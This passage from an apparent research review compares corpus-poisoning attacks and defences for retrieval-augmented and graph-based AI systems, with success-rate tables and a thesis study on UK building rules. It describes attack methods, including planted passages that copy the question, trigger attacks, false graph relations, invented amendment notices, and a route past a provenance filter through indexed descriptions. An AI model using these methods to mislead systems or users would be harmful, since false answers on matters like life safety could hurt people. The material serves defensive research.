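*Astute RAG* (2024) introduced AstuteRAG to handle poor search results and knowledge conflicts in general. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) describes its three stages. Before seeing any documents, the model writes passages from its own knowledge. It then combines these with the retrieved passages, tracking each one's source, and looks for agreement, conflicts and unreliable material. Finally, it drafts an answer from each consistent group and picks the most reliable one, partly by how many sources agree.

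This works only if the model learned the right answer and relies on it rather than the planted text. With GPT-5.2 on Natural Questions, AstuteRAG cut the success rate of direct injection from 92% to 9% and that of DenialRAG from 69% to 8%. With Mistral-7B on the same questions, DenialRAG succeeded 77% of the time despite AstuteRAG. The next table shows how much the defences depend on the generator. Each figure is the ASR averaged over the five attacks and three datasets, calculated from the published results.

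| Generator | No defence | Rewording | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 74% | 68% | 70% | 58% | 23% | 55% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 75% | 70% | 60% | 58% | 26% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75% | 72% | 40% | 57% | 18% | 26% |
| GPT-5-mini | 69% | 65% | 21% | 53% | 16% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 70% | 20% | 57% | 21% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 46% | 42% | 17% | 33% | 9% | 43% |

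AstuteRAG is far more effective on GPT-4o-mini than on the newer GPT-5-mini, and it has almost no effect on DeepSeek-V4-flash. An operator would therefore have to test it on the exact model in use.

Zhurekbay and colleagues do not report clean accuracy under any of the defences, so any loss of accuracy that accompanied these reductions is unknown. The test questions also give AstuteRAG an advantage because they are about public facts that the models may well have learned, unlike the contents of a company's private records.

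Some researchers are working in the opposite direction. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *FIDES*, want generators to follow retrieved text more closely, because a model that clings to outdated knowledge also gives wrong answers. At each step t, their method computes the scores for the next token as

z = (1 + α_t) · z_with − α_t · z_without,

where z_with and z_without are the model's scores with and without the retrieved passage. The weight α_t rises when the two runs disagree. On NQ-Swap, where the passages contain false answers, the method raised Llama 3-8B's agreement with the passage from 70% to 88%. Yu and colleagues count this as an improvement, but in a poisoning test each of those answers would be a successful attack. They acknowledge that the method can faithfully follow evidence that an attacker has edited.

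### When a mention counts as a success

The scoring rule can change which defence looks best. Dahal and Xiong ran PoisonedRAG on 100 questions each from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, with Llama-3-8B as the generator. They recorded each response with and without poison, and with and without a defence. They write the net benefit of a defence as

N = P − J,

where P is the share of questions on which the defence removes the attacker's answer from the response and J is the share on which it introduces that answer. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, TrustRAG removed the answer from 20 responses and introduced it into 20 others. By substring matching, it achieved nothing.

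They then read all 40 pairs of responses. Sixteen of the 20 removals were real, but only 6 of the 20 additions were. In the other 14 additions, the defended system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. The table shows the effect of scoring on Natural Questions, with one planted passage. "Keyword voting" is their adaptation of RobustRAG.

| Defence | Contains the attacker's answer | Judged to endorse it |
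|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 42% |
| Cautionary prompt | 70% | 55% |
| Keyword voting | 42% | 20% |
| TrustRAG | 46% | 7% |

Keyword voting beats TrustRAG when scored by substring matching, but TrustRAG is clearly better when a language model judges endorsement. The judge left some responses undecided, so the true endorsement rates could be somewhat higher.

The DenialRAG study uses substring matching, which probably overstates attack success most for defences that lead the generator to discuss the conflict. TrustRAG's average attack success rate of 53% may therefore include many responses that rejected the false answer. The number is uncertain because Dahal and Xiong compared the two scoring rules on PoisonedRAG's passages, not on those of the other four attacks.

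### RAG Security Bench and its trigger attacks

RAG Security Bench divides its attacks into three classes. Seven attacks, including versions of PoisonedRAG and CorruptRAG, try to make the system give an answer the attacker has chosen. Three try to make it refuse chosen questions, which the benchmark calls denial of service. The other three, AgentPoison, BadRAG and Phantom, try to make it refuse when a trigger appears. The benchmark does not test triggers that produce a false answer or a hostile opinion.

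The table shows the ASR on Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini. In JamOracle, one of the denial-of-service attacks, a language model writes the planted text to provoke a refusal.

| Attack | No defence | Rewording | Perplexity | InstructRAG | TrustRAG | RobustRAG | AstuteRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 62% | 60% | 57% | 5% | 31% | 58% |
| CorruptRAG, AK | 88% | 83% | 89% | 62% | 4% | 26% | 69% |
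| JamOracle | 87% | 97% | 88% | 0% | 1% | 11% | 1% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 48% | 100% | 4% | 2% | 49% | 8% |
| BadRAG | 35% | 34% | 35% | 15% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| Phantom | 0% | 30% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 14% | 0% |

InstructRAG and AstuteRAG prevent most of the refusals that planted passages cause, but not most of the false answers. A generator that falls back on its own knowledge can answer instead of saying "I don't know", but it may still give a plausible false answer from a planted passage instead of the true one. Paraphrasing halves AgentPoison's success rate, probably because it removes or changes the trigger.

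Phantom's success rates under rewording and RobustRAG probably come from refusals that the attack did not cause. Even without a defence, Phantom's passages never reached the top five. Any "I don't know" counts as a success, and Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that adding a trigger often caused that response without any poison. They removed the questions where this happened, but a defence that changes the question or splits up the evidence can still cause refusals on the questions that remain.

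Phantom failed even without a defence because the benchmark ranks passages by cosine similarity, so a planted passage cannot gain by having a long embedding. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues switched to the inner product, Phantom's ASR rose from 0% to 97% on Natural Questions, and BadRAG's rose from 35% to 81%. Cosine similarity is therefore a simple protection against these two attacks as published, although an attacker who knew about it could optimise for direction alone. It did not stop AgentPoison, which succeeded at least 99% of the time on four of the five original datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, AgentPoison's passages filled the top five places but never caused a refusal.

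Adding correct passages to the corpus helped more than most of the defences. With five extra passages per question, the ASR on Natural Questions fell from 62% to 11% for black-box PoisonedRAG and from 88% to 50% for CorruptRAG's AK variant. With 30, the rates were 3% and 20%. But each extra passage began with a copy of the target question, followed by text that supported the right answer. This is PoisonedRAG's method applied to the correct answer, and it requires the operator to know both the question and its answer in advance.

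The benchmark also covers six RAG systems with more elaborate designs, and conversations, images and agents. Poison written for ordinary RAG still worked in many of them. FLARE, which first drafts an answer and searches only if the model gives that answer a low probability, was much more resistant because it often retrieved nothing. Attacks were also weaker in conversations, where the system rewrites each question using the earlier turns, but agents remained highly vulnerable.

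### Attackers who know the defence

The attacker in the DenialRAG study does not know which defence is in use, so the results do not show how well the defences would work against one who does. Such an attacker could avoid TrustRAG's clustering by planting a single passage, or several in different styles. Against AstuteRAG, they could target obscure facts that the model never learned. RobustRAG's certificate holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defence, but not if they can plant more passages than the limit.

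Surveys disagree about how often researchers test defences against attackers who know about them. Xu and colleagues write that few defences are tested this way, and name RobustRAG and RAGShield as notable exceptions. RAGShield checks numerical claims against other sources and dates, which could expose a planted episode count if the corpus contains enough genuine ones. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026) finds the practice more common. Of 47 studies on corpus poisoning, prompt injection and provenance failures, it rates 51% as low concern for this kind of testing. The two surveys cover different sets of studies, which may explain much of the disagreement. *Protection Is Not One Event* also reports that defences that appear to work routinely fail against attackers who adapt to them.

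## Defences for graph-based systems, and a matched test of text and graph attacks

A defence that checks retrieved passages covers only part of a graph-based system's input. The generator may also receive entities, relations and summaries that a language model wrote while building the index, and any of these can carry poison. Liang and colleagues tested five defences in this setting against their GRAGPoison attack, which plants false relations that several questions depend on.

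### Five defences against GRAGPoison

For the first test, GPT-4o reworded each question in five ways. The attack's average success rate fell by 2.9 percentage points on the medical questions and by 1.5 points or less on the other three datasets. Rewording has little effect because a question about mitigating Stuxnet still mentions Stuxnet however it is phrased, so the system still finds the same entity.

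Liang and colleagues then changed GraphRAG's prompt so that the generator could use its own knowledge as well as the retrieved material. This lowered the attack's success rate by 0.9 to 5.8 points. They did not ask the model to check the retrieved facts, so this is a milder defence than AstuteRAG. GRAGPoison also dates its invented changes after the model's training ended, which leaves the model with little basis for rejecting them.

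Comparing several answers helped slightly more. The system answered each question three times with some randomness, and a language model compared the reasoning, on the theory that conflicting evidence makes the reasoning vary. This stopped roughly 10% of the attacks on the geography and medical questions but was ineffective on the cyber-security questions.

They also tried to find the planted text by its perplexity. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted text scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC was 0.53 for text written by GPT-4o and 0.68 for text written by Llama 3.1-8B. Even with the Llama text, catching 80% of the poison meant flagging 60% of the clean text. In a corpus of 10,000 clean texts and 100 planted ones, such a filter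 would discard 6,000 clean texts to catch 80 planted ones. (It is unclear which model produced the scores. The study names cl100k_base, which splits text into tokens but does not assign probabilities.)

Park and colleagues report that more than 99% of their changes to a finished index also get past perplexity filtering and rewording. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the tested changes were false links and altered importance scores, which contain very little text for a filter for unnatural prose to check.

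### Trust labels

The only defence with a large effect was labelling each text with a trustworthiness rating. Liang and colleagues added a sentence to every text in the MuSiQue corpus, rating planted text 3 out of 5 and clean text 5 out of 5. GRAGPoison's success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%.

But the researchers assigned the labels knowing which texts they had planted. An operator who had that information could delete the poison. In practice, the operator would have to rate sources, and some genuine documents would get a 3 while a poisoned page on a trusted wiki got a 5. The experiment had no such mistakes, so it does not measure their effect.

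It is better evidence that a graph-based system responds to warnings, although the system still answered nearly half the questions wrongly when the labels were perfectly accurate. Some of those errors would be ordinary mistakes, and others may have occurred because the label was lost during indexing. Liang and colleagues suggest storing a trust level with every entity, relation and summary, and using it in both ranking and answering, but they have not built this.

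### Checking each step, or training the generator

HoG-GRAG, which Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented at ACL 2026, is designed for multi-hop questions. According to Yingyan He, it splits the question into ordered sub-questions, checks each step for inconsistencies caused by poisoning, and removes the entities and relations it flags as compromised.

This could help with the Stuxnet question. The first step would be to find which technique Stuxnet uses, and the second to find what mitigates that technique. GRAGPoison plants its main false relation at the first step, so a check there would find two competing techniques. Deciding which to remove is harder, because the planted text presents the false one as an update, and a genuine update would look the same.

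Another proposal in He's literature review has a similar problem. It is a protocol that uses relations' timestamps and a confidence score to settle conflicts between them before they enter the graph. If the protocol favours newer claims, it could help GRAGPoison and KEPo, since both present the falsehood as the latest development.

*DMI-RAG*, a 2026 conference poster by Fei, Fei and colleagues, instead trains the generator to cope with a damaged graph. The researchers corrupted 30% of the edges with equal shares of insertions, deletions and altered relations. On HotpotQA, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 46.2% to 39.8%, a relative loss of 13.9%, compared with 29.9% for the best rival method. The training took three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 high-end processors. This broad damage differs from GRAGPoison, which needs only a few believable relations,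 and the poster doesn't report how often an attacker could make the system give a chosen wrong answer.

### A matched test on building rules

The evidence that GRAGPoison outperforms text poisoning came from its designers' own experiments. A master's thesis by He, dated November 2026, compares the two kinds of attack on one LightRAG index, with the same questions, scoring and number of planted passages. The hypotheses, tests and thresholds were pre-registered before the first attack. One hypothesis was that the graph attack would succeed more often.

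The corpus was two volumes of official guidance on UK building regulations, which LightRAG divided into 850 passages and turned into a graph of 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. One family of DeepSeek models built the index and answered the questions. The 150 questions were about specific requirements, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and 93 of them were directly relevant to life safety.

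The text attack followed PoisonedRAG and placed a copy of the question above a paragraph that imitated a regulation and gave a false value. The graph attack adapted GRAGPoison. It chose an entity that appears in more than one part of the regulations, such as hot water, and planted a false relation about where a rule applies. Each attack used five passages per question. An answer counted as a success if it contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required correct values and was not a refusal. The system answered every question three times, and the attack had to succeed in at least two of the three answers.

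Text poisoning succeeded on 33 questions (22%) and graph poisoning on 22 (15%).

| | Graph attack succeeded | Graph attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| **Text attack succeeded** | 13 | 20 |
| **Text attack failed** | 9 | 108 |

Only the 29 questions on which the attacks had different outcomes help to compare them. If the attacks were equally effective, a split of at least 20 to 9 in favour of text would occur about 3% of the time. That is not strong enough evidence to conclude that text poisoning works better, because the study tested several main hypotheses, which made the strictest threshold 0.7%, and had predicted that the graph attack would be more effective. The results clearly don't support that prediction.

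The system cited a planted passage in every answer, even when the attacker planted only one, so retrieval did not limit the text attack. Planting five passages instead of one raised the attack's success rate from about 13% to 24% of individual answers and the planted share of cited references from about 22% to 42%. The correct passages were still present but made up less of the evidence.

### Why GRAGPoison did better in its own tests

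Liang and colleagues also tested both attacks on LightRAG and found much higher success rates than those in He's study, partly because they counted any wrong answer as a success. A closer match to their measure is He's separate record of how often the correct value was missing, whatever replaced it. The ranges below cover Liang and colleagues' four datasets and the two halves of He's question set.

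| Attack on LightRAG | Liang and colleagues: any wrong answer | He: correct value missing | He: attacker's value in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, based on PoisonedRAG | 57–63% | 60–62% | 22–27% |
| Graph, based on GRAGPoison | 77–95% | 50–52% | 17–18% |

With the more lenient measure, the two studies' results for text poisoning nearly match, though this may be partly coincidence because the measures treat incomplete answers differently. For graph poisoning, the results still differ by at least 25 points. Liang and colleagues also report success rates of 74% to 95% on Microsoft's GraphRAG when only the attacker's chosen answer counts, so scoring cannot fully explain the gap.

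The type of question probably matters more. GRAGPoison targeted multi-hop questions, where one false relation could lead the system along the wrong path through the graph. Most of the building questions ask for a value that appears in a single paragraph or table. The system can find that value without following a path, and a false relation about hot water does not change it in the source text.

Of the 143 building questions for which the graph attack could be constructed, 60 shared the attacked entity with another target, which is the kind of overlap GRAGPoison exploits. The graph attack trailed the text attack by 3.3 points on those questions and by 8.4 points on the others. A smaller gap on the overlapping questions is expected, but the sample is too small to rule out chance. Allowing five passages per question also removes GRAGPoison's saving in planted text.

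The building version also omitted GRAGPoison's claim that the false relation is more recent, in order to isolate the effect of attacking the graph. That claim had strengthened the original attack, so a separate test used it in three cases, each with an invented notice of a 2026 amendment. One notice lowered the required height of a roof guard from 1,100 to 1,000 millimetres. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that the amendment had replaced the original rule. None counted as a success under the main scoring rule, because they also mentioned the original value. Three cases are too few to give a reliable success rate, but they suggest that the main comparison left out one of the most effective parts of GRAGPoison.

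The disagreement therefore shows that an attack on shared relations does not always beat planted text, especially when each answer is in one place. It does not show that the original GRAGPoison would lose on these questions, or that a graph protects a system from poisoning. In a smaller follow-up without the graph, text poisoning lowered accuracy on the targeted questions from 92% to 71%, so the text attack does not need a graph. The follow-up's conditions differed too much from those of the main experiment to measure the graph's effect.

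### Three defences in eight combinations

He then tested three defences, alone and in every combination, against the graph attack on 72 questions.

The provenance filter ranks passages before the generator sees them. It uses a list of approved documents, each with a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. A passage's score is

α · similarity + β · trust − γ · outlier,

where α, β and γ are fixed weights. The outlier term penalises near-duplicates, unusual style and passages that only one search route finds. Trust was 2 for every passage from an approved document and −1 for every planted one, which pushed the planted passages out of the prompt.

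The graph check compares numerical relations with a table of 145 correct values and deletes any relations that conflict with it. The answer check uses a language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. It compares each sentence of the answer with its cited evidence and withholds the answer unless the evidence supports it.

In the table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer in both accuracy columns. The last column covers the 78 questions that the attacker did not target, and its figure for all three defences comes from the reported effects of the separate layers.

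| Defences | ASR | Refusal rate, targeted | Accuracy, targeted | Accuracy, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42% | 90% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 86% | 92% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 45% | 87% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72% | 5% | 15% |
| Provenance filter and graph check | 1.9% | 1% | 84% | 91% |
| Provenance filter and answer check | 0% | 77% | 19% | 32% |
| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 69% | 7% | 18% |
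| All three | 0% | 80% | 17% | 23% |

The attack success rate was 0% with all three defences and 2.3% with the provenance filter alone. But the full defence refused 80% of the targeted questions and answered only 17% correctly, less than half as many as the undefended system. The attack success rate does not show this loss because, as usually defined, it counts both refusals and correct answers as failed attacks.

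Accuracy on answered questions alone is also misleading. The full defence was right 82% of the time when it answered, but it answered only about 20% of the targeted questions, and

0.20 × 0.82 ≈ 0.17.

The answer check lowered accuracy on untargeted questions by up to 74 points, so the system would have lost most of its usefulness even without an attack.

This is partly a fault of the implementation. LightRAG cites whole files instead of individual passages, so the check compared each sentence with a lot of unrelated text. In the main run, every withheld answer had been classified as neither supported nor contradicted by the evidence. The check never identified a contradiction. A version that compared each sentence with the right passage might refuse far fewer questions.

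The other problem is that a planted passage supports the attacker's answer, and better citations would not solve this. Without the provenance filter, 115 wrong answers passed the check, and 110 of them cited planted text. The checking model was also more confident about these than about the correct answers.

The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table of correct numbers covered only about half the questions, and the check deleted relations but left the planted passages in place. The attack also used false claims about where a rule applied, which could not be detected by checking the table.

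Nor do the benefits of the defences add up. With A for accuracy on the targeted questions, the interaction between the provenance filter and the answer check is

[A(both) − A(answer check)] − [A(filter) − A(none)].

The filter raised accuracy by 43.5 points on its own but by only 14.8 points when the answer check was also on, an interaction of −28.7 points. The filter removed the poison, which made many more correct answers possible, but the answer check then withheld most of them. Testing each defence separately would not have shown how they perform together.

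He also built attacks designed to evade each defence, but none succeeded against all three together. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the provenance filter removed every planted passage regardless of its content, and the attacker did not use the answer check's verdicts to revise the text. All the defence tests used the graph attack, so they did not measure how well the combinations would stop the more successful text attack.

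### How filtered documents still reached the model

The provenance filter had the best results in the table. In its standard configuration, with no poison in the index, the estimated change in accuracy was zero, although the data could not rule out a loss of up to 4.6 points. However, accuracy fell by 32 points when the outlier term used a different search route through the graph.

Every genuine document in that test was on the approved list, so trust could not affect their order. To test the harder case of a genuine document that nobody has approved yet, he added a real 2026 amendment to the corpus and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. He kept the provenance filter on throughout.

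| Status of the amendment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Not in the corpus | 3 of 20 |
| In the corpus but not approved | 17 of 20 |
| In the corpus and approved | 16 of 20 |

The system answered as well with the amendment unapproved as with it approved, although the filter should have made the unapproved amendment almost useless. The filter kept the amendment's passages out of the prompt, but the amendment's content still got in through the descriptions of entities and relations written during indexing. LightRAG had merged these with descriptions from other documents and kept no record of which document each statement came from, so they reached the generator unfiltered.

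He recorded the full prompt for the 16 questions where the amendment's wording was distinctive enough to recognise. That wording appeared in the descriptions for 14 of them and never in the passages.

Poison can take the same route. With only the provenance filter on, the attack still succeeded in 5 of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted passage. Adding the graph check left 4 such answers. He took two questions from a later run where this happened and recorded the prompts for each three times. The false claim was in the descriptions every time and never in the passages. These numbers are small, but the attacker had not written the text for this route. An attacker who knew about it could write claims more likely to survive extraction.

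The obvious fix is to approve documents before indexing them, so that nothing from an unapproved document enters the graph. However, the filter seemed not to reduce accuracy only because descriptions from the unapproved amendment were still in the graph. Without them, the system would effectively lack the amendment, and it answered only 3 of the 20 questions correctly when the amendment was absent. An operator would therefore have to approve genuine updates quickly. The alternative is to record which documents each description came from, which is difficult when a single description combines statements from several documents.

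### Wrong answers in a confident tone

Poisoning made the answers much less accurate but barely changed how certain they sounded. Across all 150 questions, about half of which the attack targeted, accuracy fell from 89.6% to 68.0%. The share of strongly assertive answers, which used words such as "must" or "shall" without hedging, fell only from 62.8% to 58.6%, a drop that could be due to chance.

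Asking the model how confident it was did not help much. In a later test with the text attack, the model gave 75% of its answers the highest rating on a five-point scale, compared with 95% without poison. Answers with the highest rating were correct 62% of the time with poison in the index and 91% without it. On the targeted questions alone, only 12% of the top-rated answers were correct.
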